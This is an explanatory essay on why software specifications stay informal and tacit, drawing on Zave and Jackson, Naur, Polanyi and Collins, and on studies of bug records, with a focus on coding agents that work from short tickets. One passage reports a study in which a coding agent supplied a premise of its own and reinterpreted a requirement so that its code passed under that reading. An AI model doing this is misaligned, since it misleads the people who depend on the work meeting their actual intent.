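# Why software specifications are informal and tacit, and what that means for automating code changes without a human to say what was intended

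## What is a software specification, and what does the person behind it supply?

A software specification describes what a program must do. *Requirements Problem and Solution Concepts for Adaptive Systems Engineering* (Jureta, 2015) describes specifications that range from to-do lists that merely hint at what people expect to formal documents that a machine can check. Everyday changes to existing software usually start near the to-do list end. Someone writes a ticket, a short request such as a bug report or a feature request, and a developer turns it into code. The developer has to meet the intended specification of the change, which is everything the change must satisfy to be what the software's owners want, whether or not anyone has written it down. An implicit requirement is a part of the intended specification that the ticket doesn't state.

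Developers have always filled in what specifications leave out by asking, remembering and using their judgement. These omissions have become a more pressing problem now that people hand tickets to coding agents, language models that read files, run commands and edit code in a loop. Lahiri (2026), in *Intent Formalization*, calls the difference between what a user means and what a program does the "intent gap". He regards it as an old problem that AI makes much larger, because agents produce code faster than people can review it.

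### From ticket to merge

A team keeps its program in a repository, which stores the files and the history of every change to them. On GitHub, a widely used host for repositories, tickets are called "issues", and Microsoft's *Get started with GitHub issues* explains that team members can assign, label and discuss them. A developer who takes on an issue opens a branch, a separate line of work that leaves the main version of the code alone, and saves edits there as commits. The developer then opens a pull request, a proposal to merge the branch into the main version. GitHub's *About pull requests* describes a workflow in which automated checks run on the proposal, collaborators discuss it line by line, the author revises it, and someone merges it once it has passed the required checks and reviews. Many of the checks are tests, small programs that run the code on chosen inputs and compare the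 result with an expected one, so they cover only behaviour that somebody thought to specify.

Code review covers some of the rest. Google asks for three approvals. Another engineer checks that the code is correct and understandable and does what its author claims. An owner of that part of the codebase agrees that the change belongs there, and is more likely than a peer to ask whether the team has the expertise to maintain the new code. A reviewer with a company qualification in the programming language checks style and good practice. One person often fills all three roles. In open-source projects, the owner's role falls to a maintainer, who is responsible for the codebase and accepts or rejects changes to it.

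Coding agents follow the same process. When someone assigns an issue to GitHub's Copilot agent, it creates a branch and opens a draft pull request linked to the issue, according to Microsoft's *Assigning, tracking, and troubleshooting Copilot Cloud Agent tasks*. Any required approval must come from a reviewer other than the person who requested the work, according to GitHub's *Review output from Copilot*. In this arrangement, the agent writes the code, but people still write the issue and accept the result.

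### The satisfaction argument

The standard account of when a specification is sufficient comes from Pamela Zave and Michael Jackson, who published "Four Dark Corners of Requirements Engineering" in 1997. They distinguish three kinds of statement. A requirement expresses something the customer wants to be true in the world. A statement of domain knowledge describes what is true of the world anyway, with or without the program. A specification describes how the machine must behave at the points where it touches the world, and a programmer can implement it directly. With R for the requirements, W for the facts about the world and S for the specification, the condition is

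S, W ⊢ R

which means that R follows by proof from S and W together. (The 1997 paper has K, for knowledge, in place of W.) Requirements in this sense concern the world outside the computer. On that subject, Zave writes, the environment "is not the most important thing--it is the only thing".

Jackson (1997), in *The meaning of requirements*, illustrates the argument with a lift. The customer's requirement, R, is that the lift comes when someone presses the button. The computer cannot move the car directly, but it can set the motor's direction, switch the motor on and off, and read sensors. W contains the facts that link the motor and sensors to the car's movement. With the motor on and set to "up", the car starts to rise within 0.2 seconds. The sensor at each floor is on while the car is anywhere from 8.25 inches below the floor to 0.25 inch above it. A rising car travels another 8 inches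 after the motor stops. S can therefore require the computer to set the motor to "up", switch it on, wait for the sensor at the right floor to come on, and then switch the motor off, which stops the car 0.25 inch below the floor.

Suppose the car actually travels another 12 inches. The same program, running without a fault, then leaves its passengers with a step of nearly four inches. A programmer who checked the code against S would find nothing wrong, because the mistake is a false belief about the shaft.

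Zave and Jackson also give five conditions for finishing work on requirements, which Jureta quotes in full. Two call for proofs that R follows from S and the domain knowledge, and that S and the domain knowledge do not contradict each other. A third restricts the form of S. The other two require only that someone has validated, or "checked informally", R and the domain knowledge. The customer must find the requirements acceptable and complete, and the domain knowledge must be true. The proofs therefore rest on two judgements that people make without proof. Lahiri reaches the same conclusion from present-day tools, writing that a specification has no oracle "other than the user". An oracle is any procedure for deciding whether a program's behaviour is correct.

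Ordinary words also cause trouble. Jackson asks of an imaginary airline system, "Is a flight that is cancelled a flight?" Airline staff get by without an answer, but a program that counts flights needs one. His more serious example is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, where a control panel indicated that a valve was shut when it was open. The indicator tracked the current in the electromagnet that moved the valve, and Jackson traces the mistake to the lack of an explicit account of what "shut" referred to.

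Jureta criticizes the formula for counting any specification that passes as a solution and treating no solution as better than another. Once customers have preferences as well as demands, someone has to compare the candidates, and the two proofs don't provide a way to do that. Whether a specification passes also depends on whose beliefs go into W. Wang and Zhang (2026), in *Eliciting and Mitigating Specification Satisficing in Coding Agents*, borrow the argument to describe agents that add premises of their own. In one of their cases, the task was to write a method that repairs failed fields in a record "while preserving structured fields", meaning the fields that had already converted correctly. The agent interpreted this as allowing new data to overwrite those fields. Its code met the requirement under that premise but not under the task description, and it failed two of 69 tests.

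### An invented ticket

A ticket usually contains a piece of R and very little of W. Suppose a company sells billing software to small firms, and a ticket in its repository reads, in full: "Add CSV export to the invoices page." CSV (comma-separated values) is a plain-text format for tables that spreadsheet programs can open.

A developer learns from the ticket that the software must have a CSV export that users can reach from the invoices page.

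The code supplies some of the missing details. The customers page already has an export button, which shows where to put the new one and how to label it. The program stores amounts as whole cents, which the export will have to convert. Only users with an accountant's login can open the invoices page, so the export should have the same restriction.

Other details are known only to colleagues. The customers page builds its file with a library that the team retired last spring because it garbled accented names. The old code still runs, and nobody has replaced it yet. The company's largest customer loads every export into a spreadsheet that expects semicolons between the columns and dates with the day first. That customer's account manager could explain this in a minute. Copying the customers page is normally sensible, but a developer who does so here will pick the wrong library and may well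 produce a file that the largest customer cannot use.

The remaining question is whether the file should include cancelled invoices. Including them makes the total of the amount column too high, while omitting them leaves gaps in the invoice numbers that an auditor may ask about. The head of finance would have a view, but nobody has asked her. Because nobody has decided yet, the answer isn't in the code, the chat logs or anyone's memory.

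In the satisfaction argument, the customer's spreadsheet belongs to W, and the cancelled invoices are a case missing from R, much like Jackson's cancelled flight. The retired library belongs to neither, because it concerns the inside of the program, and Jackson excludes such demands from his narrow sense of "requirement" (one of his examples is that the programs must be written in Ada). The owners would still reject the change because of the library, so the intended specification has to be wider than R.

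A request is underspecified if it leaves open choices that will affect how people judge the result. Researchers who grade coding agents often run into such requests. *TESTJACK* (Yao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) divides a task's requirements into those the request states and those that follow from the request combined with the repository's documented behaviour. It separates both from incidental choices in the reference solution, which the request left open. In one of its cases, which also involves CSV, the request asked for a way to give an output file's name after a colon but did not mention file paths that themselves contain a colon. The reference solution handled such paths and many agents' solutions did not, which *TESTJACK* counts as a defect of the request. This division works for tasks in which everything relevant is written down. It does not cover the retired library, because a fact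 that only a colleague knows does not follow from any document.

### What guessing costs

Even a very short request can force a developer or an agent that cannot ask questions to guess what was meant. Lahiri's example is an instruction to remove duplicates from a list of integers. Given 1, 2, 3, 2, 4, one programmer will return 1, 2, 3, 4, keeping one copy of each number, and another will return 1, 3, 4, dropping every number that occurs twice. Most people would probably guess the first. A single guess of this kind carries little risk, but a change that requires several is risky.

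If a ticket leaves k independent choices open and a guesser gets each one right with probability p, the probability of getting them all right is p^k. The invoice ticket leaves at least five open: which library to use, which separator, which order for the dates, whether the export follows the filters the user has set on the page, and what to do with cancelled invoices. With five choices and p = 0.8, the guesser gets the whole change right about one time in three (0.8^5 ≈ 0.33).

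| Chance of getting each choice right | 5 choices | 10 choices | 20 choices |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 0.33 | 0.11 | 0.01 |
| 0.90 | 0.59 | 0.35 | 0.12 |
| 0.95 | 0.77 | 0.60 | 0.36 |
| 0.99 | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.82 |

These values of p are illustrative, not measured. The calculation also counts a change as wrong even if a reviewer could fix the one bad guess in a minute. For the cancelled invoices, "right" can only mean that the head of finance will agree afterwards.

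The assumption of independence is often false. In the example, the library, the separator and the date order are related. A developer who copies the customers page may miss all three, while one who spends ten minutes with an experienced colleague may get all three right. Without independence, five choices at 0.8 each can give any overall probability from 0 to 0.8. The probability is 0.8 if the guesser's errors always occur together, so that a fifth of attempts contain all five and the rest contain none. It is 0 if the errors never coincide, because each of the five then spoils a different fifth of the attempts. Errors that cluster therefore raise the chance of a perfect change above 0.33, but they also put more errors, on average, in each bad change. Wang and Zhang point out that once an agent has written code for a choice, an early mistake carries over into the later steps.

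For a similar reason, repeated attempts help less than they would if they were independent. Five independent attempts, each with a 0.33 chance of being fully correct, would include at least one correct change about 86 per cent of the time. But Yao and colleagues observe that attempts at the same task often fail for the same reasons, so later attempts tend to repeat the first one's error. Even when one of the five attempts is right, someone has to be able to identify it.

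### Recalling, recognising, deciding

The alternative to guessing is to ask a human specification oracle, a person who can say what was intended, judge whether a change meets that intent, and decide what is still open. These are separate jobs, and one person may be good at some but not others.

Sometimes a person supplies a fact from memory, as when a colleague recalls why the team gave up the old library. She could have written that fact down, and perhaps should have, but the computer scientist Peter Naur argued in 1985 that programmers' understanding of their program goes beyond anything they can document.

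Recognising a wrong result is easier than stating a requirement in advance. A bookkeeper who could not have listed the columns she wanted may see at a glance that a file is wrong. Lahiri describes a system called TiCoder that relies on this ability. A model writes several candidate programs, the system looks for inputs on which they disagree, and the user marks each proposed result as right, wrong or undefined. For example, when the request was to find the shared elements of two lists, a user who rejected a result containing the number 2 twice ruled out every candidate that kept duplicates. In a study of 15 professional developers, correct evaluations of AI-written code rose from 40 to 84 per cent with TiCoder. The study was small and used benchmark problems, where a person can take in the whole result at once. A file of several thousand invoices is harder to judge by eye.

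Deciding what to do about the cancelled invoices takes knowledge too, since an accountant will foresee consequences that a developer misses. But an accountant from another firm, however well informed, would have no authority to decide for this one. Zave and Jackson's conditions contain the same difference. They require domain knowledge to be true, which any competent person can check, and requirements to be acceptable to the customer, which only the customer can decide.

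Software organisations build tools that separate judging a change from having the authority to approve it. At Google, any engineer may judge that a change is correct, but an owner of the directory must also consent. An intern therefore needs an extra approval that a tech lead would not need to submit the same code to her own project. GitHub's *About code owners* describes a similar option, which lets administrators require a code owner's approval before a merge. Every Copilot code review now includes an assessment of whether the pull request is ready to approve, according to GitHub's *Copilot code review can now approve pull requests* (2026). On its own, that assessment does not count towards the requirements for merging, but an administrator can authorise Copilot to give approvals that do, and can restrict them to certain files. This setting gives the model's verdict authority without improving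 its ability to judge code.

So people can delegate authority, and they routinely do for small matters. Google's reviewers generally defer to the author's approach and should not propose alternatives out of personal opinion. But someone must grant the authority and answer for how it is used. Park (2026), in *Agentic Problem Frames*, warns of a "responsibility gap" when nobody has set an agent's limits. After an accident, no one can tell whether the model reasoned badly or its manager failed to give it rules. Most developers would choose the order of the columns in a CSV file themselves and ask finance about the cancelled invoices, but few teams have written down which questions developers can decide on their own.

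## Why is so much of a specification never written down?

The seven-word invoice ticket left out at least five conditions that the export had to satisfy. Programmers and philosophers have explained gaps like this in several ways. Writing takes effort, so authors leave out what they expect readers to work out for themselves. Some requirements are discovered only when somebody starts building. And some of what people know may be impossible to put into words. The remedy depends on the reason for the gap. If a team has merely neglected to write something down, it can pay someone to write it. If nobody has discovered the requirement yet, an early version of the program will help more than a longer document. If the knowledge can't be put into words, it has to reach the next programmer or machine some other way.

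### What authors expect readers to infer

The philosopher Paul Grice gave a general account of why people leave things out. Under his maxim of quantity, speakers should be as informative as the purpose of the conversation requires, and no more. A ticket author who followed it would not write that the exported amounts should match those on the screen, or that the button should still work tomorrow. Spelling out such things wastes time, and it can mislead readers, who start looking for a reason why the obvious was stated. Many omissions in tickets are harmless for this reason.

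The maxim works only as well as the author's guess about what the reader knows. In *Analysing Tacit Knowledge*, the sociologist of science Harry Collins uses the term "relational tacit knowledge" for things that stay unsaid "for no deep reason". Someone may be keeping a secret, or may not realise what the other person needs to hear. His earliest case comes from the 1970s, when he visited six of the seven British laboratories that were trying to build a TEA laser, which laboratories in the United States had already got working. *Tacit Knowledge and Its Antonyms*, a philosophical critique of his work, quotes his finding that no scientist managed to copy the laser from written sources alone, and that everyone who succeeded had learned something crucial from personal contact. Collins now classes much of what those scientists were missing as relational, because somebody could have written it down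 if anybody had realised that a stranger would need it.

*A Rational Design Process* (Parnas and Clements, 1986) argues that people who document a system near the end of a project have worked with it for so long that they take its major decisions for granted. They write down the small details they are afraid of forgetting. The resulting documents help readers who already know the system, but newcomers can't understand them. Parnas and Clements based this on experience and did not measure it. If they are right, the decisions that shape a program most are also the most likely to be missing from its documents.

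Even a clever reader can't always infer what was left unwritten, because there isn't always a reason to find. Brooks (1986), in *No Silver Bullet*, an essay on why software is hard to build, points out that much of the complexity in software is arbitrary. Programs have to conform to institutions and to other programs, which differ from one another only because different people designed them. No amount of skill in programming or accounting would let a developer deduce that the largest customer's spreadsheet expects semicolons.

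### Would a complete specification be code?

Suppose an author gave up relying on the reader and tried to write everything down. Gabriella Gonzalez, who writes the programming blog Haskell for all, argues in *A sufficiently detailed spec is code* (2026) that a document precise enough to produce a working program reliably will turn into code, or into something very like it. Her example is Symphony, an OpenAI program that hands tickets to coding agents. OpenAI invites readers to have an agent build Symphony from a published specification, in any programming language they like. Gonzalez found that the specification listed database fields one by one, gave pseudocode for starting the service, and set the wait before each retry by a formula:

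delay = min(10000 × 2^(attempt − 1), maximum delay)

The times are in milliseconds, so the wait starts at ten seconds and doubles after each failure, up to a cap that is normally five minutes.

The document was a sixth as long as the program that OpenAI supplied with it, but when Gonzalez had Claude Code build a Haskell version from it, the program had several bugs. Even after the error messages were gone, it made no progress on a test ticket to create an empty repository. A single failed build can't show whether the document or the agent was at fault, and agents have improved a lot since she tried this in March 2026. Her other example, YAML, doesn't depend on agents. This common format for configuration files has an extremely detailed specification and a set of conformance tests, yet most programs that implement it still depart from the specification somewhere. That is evidence against the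 hope that detail guarantees a correct program, though it doesn't show that a specification has to be code.

The usual reply is that a specification can state what must hold without saying how to achieve it. Sorting is the standard example. If a is the list that goes in and b is the list that comes out, the whole specification is

b is a rearrangement of a, and b₁ ≤ b₂ ≤ … ≤ bₙ

Many different algorithms satisfy these conditions, and some run to hundreds of lines. Similarly, Parnas and Clements say that every statement in a requirements document should be true of all acceptable products, and that any product that satisfies every statement should be acceptable.

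The example may not generalise far. "Automatic programming" meant generating a program from a statement of the problem. Brooks cites Parnas's argument that the term had only ever been a flattering name for programming in a higher-level language, since in most cases somebody still had to specify the method of solution. Brooks allowed exceptions for sorting and for some work on differential equations, where a few parameters describe the problem and experts have worked out rules for choosing a method. He found it hard to imagine how the technique could spread to ordinary software. Coding agents have since done much of that, and a developer can now ask for an export and leave the algorithm to the agent.

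But agents have not shortened the list of things the export has to do. The semicolons, the day-first dates and whatever the head of finance decides about cancelled invoices each need their own clause, because none follows from the others. A statement of what sorting must achieve is far shorter than a program that sorts, but for a billing system made up largely of local rules, the specification and the program may be nearly the same length. Gonzalez is close to right about such systems.

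Even the specification of sorting has a gap. If a program sorts lists of invoices by date and two invoices have the same date, the specification allows either to come first. A user who sorts by customer and then by date may expect the customers to stay in order within each day, but only some sorting algorithms preserve that order. Few people would think to ask for this before seeing the list come out wrong.

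### Requirements that appear during building

In the early 1980s, methodologists recommended completing the specification before starting on the program. William Swartout and Robert Balzer argued in *On the inevitable intertwining of specification and implementation* (1982) that nobody can keep the two apart. Sometimes the available technology forces a change in the specification. For example, a programmer who stores a stack (a pile of items from which the program always removes the newest) in an array of fixed size limits its depth, and the specification now has to mention that limit. Sometimes the technology suggests an addition instead. A programmer who needs a search command for a text editor may find an existing pattern-matching routine that also accepts wild cards, symbols that match any text. Wild-card search then becomes part of the editor's specification, although nobody had asked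 for it.

Brooks emphasized the client's role more. He thought that no part of building software was harder than "deciding precisely what to build", and that clients usually don't know which questions need an answer. Even asking for the new system to work like the old manual one is too simple, he argued, because clients never want exactly that. He thought no client could specify a modern product completely and correctly before trying some versions of it. He recommended building a rough prototype that performs the main functions, so that the client has something real to react to.

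Parnas and Clements list seven reasons why nobody derives a program step by step from its requirements. The first is that the people who commission software mostly do not know exactly what they want and cannot tell the developers everything they do know. Better interviews might draw out what clients know but haven't said, but they won't produce answers that clients don't have. Other reasons include details that emerge during the work and force changes to earlier decisions, changes imposed from outside, and designers' fondness for ideas they brought with them. Parnas and Clements advise developers to "fake" a rational process by writing and constantly correcting the documents that an orderly project would have produced, much as mathematicians publish a tidier proof than the one they first found. On this view a good specification can exist, but the team finishes it along with the program, too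 late to give it to whoever does the building.

Building may not be what brings the requirements out. Berry and Wing (1984) noticed that teams produced good software both when they wrote a specification first and when they built a prototype first. In each case, writing the final program was the second time somebody had thought carefully about the problem. Berry and Wing suggested, without testing it in an experiment, that this second pass might matter more than the method. The idea fits the invoice ticket fairly well. Anyone writing out the rules for the export would run into the question of cancelled invoices without touching the code, though the bookkeeper's reaction to the finished file is much harder to foresee on paper.

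### Knowledge that people cannot put into words

People may also be unable to state a requirement they know. The chemist and philosopher Michael Polanyi, in *The Tacit Dimension* (1966), started from "the fact that we can know more than we can tell". His example was that people can pick out a face among a million others, usually without being able to say how. He made a similar point about skills in *Tacit Knowing* (1962), remarking that knowing how to ride a bicycle does not enable him to tell anyone how he keeps his balance. Polanyi thought this happens because people rely on many particulars while attending to something else, and a particular loses its meaning when they turn their whole attention to it.

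Polanyi did write down a rule for the bicycle. A rider who tilts by an angle α at speed v has to steer into a curve of radius r, where

r ∝ v² / α

No cyclist rides by this formula, but a robot with fast enough reactions might. Collins, who calls bodily skills of this kind "somatic" tacit knowledge, therefore concluded that this aspect of cycling was "not quite so tacit after all". *Tacit Knowledge and Its Antonyms* objects that a robot's success doesn't change what the cyclist knows or how she knows it. The objection seems fair as a point about knowledge, but for automation the question is whether something else can do the job, and the cyclist's inability to describe her skill doesn't settle that.

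In *Tacit and Explicit Knowledge* (2010), Collins classifies "collective" tacit knowledge, which belongs to the practice of a group, as the hardest kind to state. He says a machine can take over much of a master baker's work, but judging how much variation is acceptable in the finished product depends on standards that the baker shares with other people. Similarly, a martial artist could beat an opponent with a baseball bat, but it would still not be a right move. Collins claims only that nobody can make such knowledge explicit "as far as we can foresee", and allows that some genius might do it tomorrow.

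Bodily skill matters little in programming, but relational and collective tacit knowledge are both common. The fact that the billing team retired a library is relational, since one sentence would convey it. A reviewer's sense that a change is out of keeping with the rest of the program may be collective. Collins warns that the kinds usually occur together and feel alike to newcomers who lack them, because in every case the newcomer has to talk to someone who knows. So needing a conversation does not show that the knowledge could not have been written down.

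A working copy can also depend on details that nobody knows are important. Early builders of the TEA laser copied a short top lead from existing designs without realising that its inductance mattered. *Tacit Knowledge and Its Antonyms* questions whether this was knowledge, since nobody had it. Old programs contain many similar cases. A customer's spreadsheet may depend on a blank line that no programmer chose to put at the end of a file.

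### Naur's theory of a program

Peter Naur's *Programming as Theory Building* (1985) argues that the main product of programming is the understanding that programmers build up, and that the program text and its documentation are secondary. Naur calls this understanding a theory, in the philosopher Gilbert Ryle's sense of the word. A person who has a theory can do certain things well and can also explain them, justify them and answer questions about them. To have Newton's theory, for example, a person must not only know that force equals mass times acceleration but also see that the law applies to pendulums and planets, and recognise new cases when they come up.

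Naur's main evidence was a story about a compiler, a program that translates source code into a form a computer can run. Group A had written a good compiler, and group B wanted to build on it to support a modest extension of the same language on a different computer. Under a contract, group A gave group B the annotated program text, full documentation, much additional written discussion of the design, and personal advice. Group B got its compiler, but in several major cases it proposed adding a feature with patches that would have destroyed the design's power and simplicity. The existing structure already offered what group B needed, and the documentation discussed it at length. Members of group A saw the problem instantly and suggested simple solutions within that structure.

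Other programmers in group B's organisation later took over the compiler without group A's advice. About ten years on, a member of group A learned that the compiler's original structure was still visible, but that many kinds of additions had made it useless.

In his other case, a company sold a system of about 200,000 lines for monitoring industrial production and adapted it to each customer's site. The programmers who installed it and traced its faults had worked on it full time for years, since the design stage. They relied on the annotated program text and their own memory, and could not think of any further documentation that would help. The customers' programmers had the documentation and full guidance from the company's staff, but they regularly had problems that the experienced group could easily solve.

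Naur says that a programmer's theory goes beyond the documents in at least three ways. The programmer can explain how each part of the program corresponds to something in the world, and which parts of the world the program can ignore. The programmer can also say why each part is the way it is. That explanation may cite design rules, but the judgement that those rules apply rests on direct knowledge. Finally, the programmer can respond well to a request for a change by seeing how the requested behaviour resembles something the program already does.

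Naur thought nobody could reduce the ability to see such resemblances to rules. He compared them to the similarities between human faces, tunes or tastes of wine, for which no one can state the criteria. He also took from Ryle an argument that intelligent behaviour cannot consist of following rules. People can follow a rule well or badly, so following it intelligently would require further rules about how to follow it, and so on without end.

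Naur argued that a program lives as long as a team that has its theory remains in control of it. When that team breaks up, he considered the program dead, even if it still runs and produces useful results. The death becomes visible when someone asks for a change and nobody can respond intelligently. New programmers can acquire the theory by working closely with people who already have it, much as a music student learns by playing under a teacher, but Naur called re-establishing it from documentation alone "strictly impossible". He advised organisations that had lost the original team to discard the program text and let the new team solve the problem afresh.

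### Could better documents carry the theory?

The compiler story is weaker evidence than Naur made it out to be. Group B's documents did discuss the facilities it overlooked. *Holding A Theory*, a post on the blog codepoetics, suggests that group B had the same information as group A but did not know which parts of it were relevant to the task. Group A's members could describe a better proposal once they saw a bad one, so they seem to have been able to put each piece of their knowledge into words when it was needed. But they could not have written down in advance their answers to every proposal that anyone might make.

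Miller, in *Defending the Incommunicability of Programs*, defends Naur using Ryle's distinction between knowing how and knowing that. Someone might know every true statement about juggling and still be unable to juggle. Similarly, having a theory means being ready to do many different things, and stating the theory is only one of them, so no document can be the theory. This seems right, but maintainers only need a document to help them form a theory, as a good textbook helps a student who also does the exercises. Programmers have an advantage over many students because they can change the program, run it and see what happens.

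Donald Knuth, whom Miller quotes, called Naur's impossibility claim unproved and believed that better documentation methods could communicate everything that maintenance requires. Parnas and Clements gave the example of a requirements document for the software of the A-7E aircraft, which the US Navy's research laboratory had produced in 1978 to demonstrate their process. Years later, testers were still using it to choose their tests, and people planning changes were using it to say what could and could not change. Parnas and Clements also recorded every design they had considered and rejected, with the reasons, which is much of what Naur's programmer carries in memory.

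The aircraft case also has limits. The document described flight software that already existed, so its writers did not have to foresee anything. Parnas and Clements also do not describe a team that took over the system with nothing but the documents, which is the situation Naur called hopeless. They do show that a carefully written document can stay useful for years, but most teams never put in that care. One reason, according to an engineer who writes at emptysqua.re, is that his design documents stop changing as soon as the reviewers agree, so they record where the argument stopped. He partly accepts Naur's view, but suspects that a guidebook written after the decision would convey more.

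Naur's claim about dead programs has held up less well. Goedecke (*In defense of not understanding your codebase*, 2026) calls Naur "dead wrong" about it. Goedecke says engineers at large companies revive abandoned systems all the time, and that he has done it himself by working out one path through the program from end to end, then branching out with careful changes. Starting afresh is often impossible, because a large system contains thousands of odd cases that no team could reproduce. He allows that Naur may have had smaller programs in mind. The GCC compiler grew from about a hundred thousand lines in its first version, in 1987, to more than fourteen million by 2015.

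Jani Hartikainen replies in CodeUtopia's *In defense of understanding the theory of the program* (2026) that Goedecke built a new theory and did not recover the original one. Naur's text supports that reading, because just after the words "strictly impossible" he describes revival as costly and warns that the new theory may differ from the authors' and fail to match the program text. Naur can therefore be right that the original theory is gone even if he is wrong that nobody can maintain the program without it. A new team loses the original reasons, which matters where those reasons still apply. Newcomers to the billing program could read the customers page and form a coherent theory in which the retired library is the standard way to write a file.

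Neither side has much evidence. Naur had two cases, which he had seen himself or heard about from people involved, and Goedecke relies on experience from his own career. Naur complained that nobody had tested programming methods in controlled experiments, and the same complaint applies to his claim about documents. Later researchers have counted what is missing from real tickets, which at least shows how much a theory would have to supply.

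### Could a machine build the theory?

Naur wrote that a program's theory is "inextricably bound to human beings", but his argument does not show that language models have no theory and cannot replace programmers, as Dave (2025) concludes in *Go read Peter Naur's "Programming as Theory Building" and then come back*. Naur argued that nobody can write down the criteria by which programmers see that two situations are alike. That would stop a machine whose makers had to supply the criteria, but language models learn from examples. Software now recognises faces, an example both Polanyi and Naur used, by learning in the same way, although nobody has stated the criteria for doing so. If Naur is right about similarity, people cannot hand the theory over as text, but a machine might still form its own.

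Another reason for doubt is Collins's view that machines do not have knowledge, because they do not share people's social life and intentions. If part of a program's theory is collective, an agent that reads only files may never pick that part up. Goedecke, in *Programming (with AI agents) as theory building*, has some sympathy with the view that only minds have theories, but thinks it makes no practical difference. In their logs, agents form hypotheses about a system, test them and revise them, and when he races agents to find a bug, they sometimes win. But after a quick look he rejects about 80 per cent of what his agents produce, because it doesn't fit his own understanding of the system, and only about a tenth ends up in a pull request.

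Researchers have begun to look for such theories inside the models. In *Latent Programming Horizons in Coding Agents*, Silva, Tu and Monperrus (2026) recorded the internal activity of two models during 22,714 attempts at 1,231 coding tasks. They used these recordings to train simple classifiers to infer facts about the program the agent was editing. One classifier estimated whether the current code would pass its tests. At best, it ranked a passing program above a failing one 83% of the time, where chance is 50%. Other classifiers predicted the results of the agent's future edits better than chance, up to about 25 steps ahead. So these models encode more than the text they are given. But predicting whether code passes its tests falls far short of having a theory in Naur's sense, because Group B's patches might have passed every test and yet they did not fit the design.

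*Theory of Code Space* (Sapunov, 2026) came closer to testing for design. Sapunov generated three small codebases of 27 to 30 modules and planted 15 or 16 constraints in each, such as a rule that one module must not import another directly. Agents could take 20 actions, such as opening a file, and had to write down their current picture of the architecture every three actions. Sapunov scored them from 0 to 1, with penalties for both missed and invented constraints. Claude Sonnet 4.6 did best, at 0.78, and Gemini 3 Flash scored 0.13. One model dropped components it had already found from its later descriptions, while a smaller model from the same family dropped none. The results come from single runs of models that their makers have since replaced, so the ranking means little now. The test's design matters more, because every planted constraint had left evidence in the codebase, whereas the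 billing team's decision about its library had left none.

Goedecke points out that agents, unlike Naur's programmers, also cannot keep a theory once they have built it, and start again from nothing in every session. In Naur's terms, an agent is always a new team taking over a dead program. Two 2026 papers conclude that the theory has to be stored outside the agent. *Knowledge as Code* puts it mainly in the code, where people and machines can inspect it and run it. *A Literate Programming Environment for Human and Machine Agents* prefers well-written natural language, and follows Knuth in holding that documents can convey a theory. Agents' need for a written theory doesn't prove that anyone can write a complete one, but an agent that can build most of a theory for itself needs much less from the document than Naur assumed. For the billing program, it could work out from the code how the customers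 page produces its file, but it would still need somebody to have written down that the team had given up the library, and why.

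## How much do tickets leave out, and where is the rest?

To measure what a ticket leaves out, researchers have to compare it with a second account of the same work. In field studies, the people who did the work provide this account. In studies of coding benchmarks, which are sets of programming tasks for comparing agents, it comes from hidden tests, which automatically grade an agent's change and which the agent doesn't see. Neither method shows what share of a specification a typical ticket contains, but both give some idea of where the rest is.

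### What the record of a bug leaves out

In *The Secret Life of Bugs*, Aranda and Venolia (2009) reconstructed the histories of ten bugs that Microsoft engineers had recently closed. They picked nine at random from three product divisions and asked customer support for a tenth that had come from a customer. They began with each bug's entry in the bug database and worked backwards. They interviewed the people who had last dealt with the bug, read the documents and emails those people mentioned, and then contacted whoever had written them. They interviewed 26 people in all.

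They also kept a separate version of each history for each level of effort, so it is possible to see what each kind of evidence added. These are the totals of the events they logged:

| Evidence | All ten bugs | Without the three longest histories |
|---|---|---|
| The bug's database entry | 103 | 56 |
| Plus an automated search of email and other records | 315 | 107 |
| Plus a person's close reading of all of it | 519 | 113 |
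| Plus interviews | 617 | 118 |

The database entries yielded about a sixth as many events as the full histories. Most of the rest existed in electronic form, but often nothing linked it to the bug. Someone might note, for instance, that another group's worries about speed would go into a separate bug, without giving that bug's number. In 2009 only a person could follow such a reference. A language model with access to the mail could now do much of that work, but it could not recover what people said only in the interviews.

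For the seven shorter histories, the interviews added only five events. That count understates the interviews' value, because they were the main way to find out why people had acted as they did. The records did not explain, for example, why one team had declined to fix a bug or why one tester had filed a report although she suspected a false alarm. Even with every electronic trace, nine of the ten histories lacked important details. The database entries were incomplete in all ten cases and wrong or misleading in seven.

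Aranda and Venolia then surveyed 1,500 Microsoft employees about the last bug each had helped to resolve, and 110 replied. The steps for reproducing the bug were missing, incomplete or inaccurate in 18 per cent of the records, the root cause in 26 per cent and the corrective action in 35 per cent. These figures are rough because so few people replied, but they come from people who had just reread the record and knew what had happened.

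Neither set of numbers measures a specification directly. The study was about how people coordinate, so many of the missing events are conversations that the next developer doesn't need to know about. But the study also makes tickets look more complete than they are when work starts, because it examined records at the end of a bug's life, after people had been adding to them for days or months. A developer who picks up a new ticket has only the first entry.

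### Questions that only a colleague could answer

Watching developers work makes it easier to see what information they need. In *Information Needs in Collocated Software Development Teams*, Ko, DeLine and Venolia (2007) observed 17 Microsoft developers for about 90 minutes each and noted what information they looked for, where they looked and whether they found it. The researchers sorted the searches into 21 kinds.

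Some of these questions were about the code itself, such as where a function was defined or what called it, and developers answered them easily with ordinary programming tools. Finding out what had put a program into a faulty state was harder. A chart from the study, reproduced in *The Next IDE* (Venolia, 2010), shows that developers put off such searches more often than they completed them. But anyone with enough time could still find the answer by running the program and inspecting it, which coding agents can also do.

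The most difficult questions were about design. Developers wanted to know what a program was supposed to do, why somebody had written code a particular way, and what a change would affect. They often had to postpone the task because the only person who knew was unavailable. Running the program does not help much, since it shows what the code does whether or not anybody intended it.

Ko and colleagues also observed how developers handled tickets with too little information. Developers relied on bug reports for the steps to reproduce a failure, but even detailed steps could omit a crucial part of the setup. Some developers connected remotely to the reporter's machine so that they could see the whole configuration. Others guessed at changes to their own settings until the failure appeared. Developers rejected reports that were too unclear, which an agent can't do if it has to produce a change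 from whatever text it receives.

Functions written by other teams also came with implicit rules, such as which one to call first. Developers worked these out from documentation, examples and colleagues, so a developer who asked a colleague might have been able to find the answer elsewhere. The study covered everything the developers did during a single session, not only work on tickets, and all of them were volunteers at one company who sat near their teammates. It shows that developers regularly need knowledge that isn't in the ticket, but not how often a ticket would fail without it.

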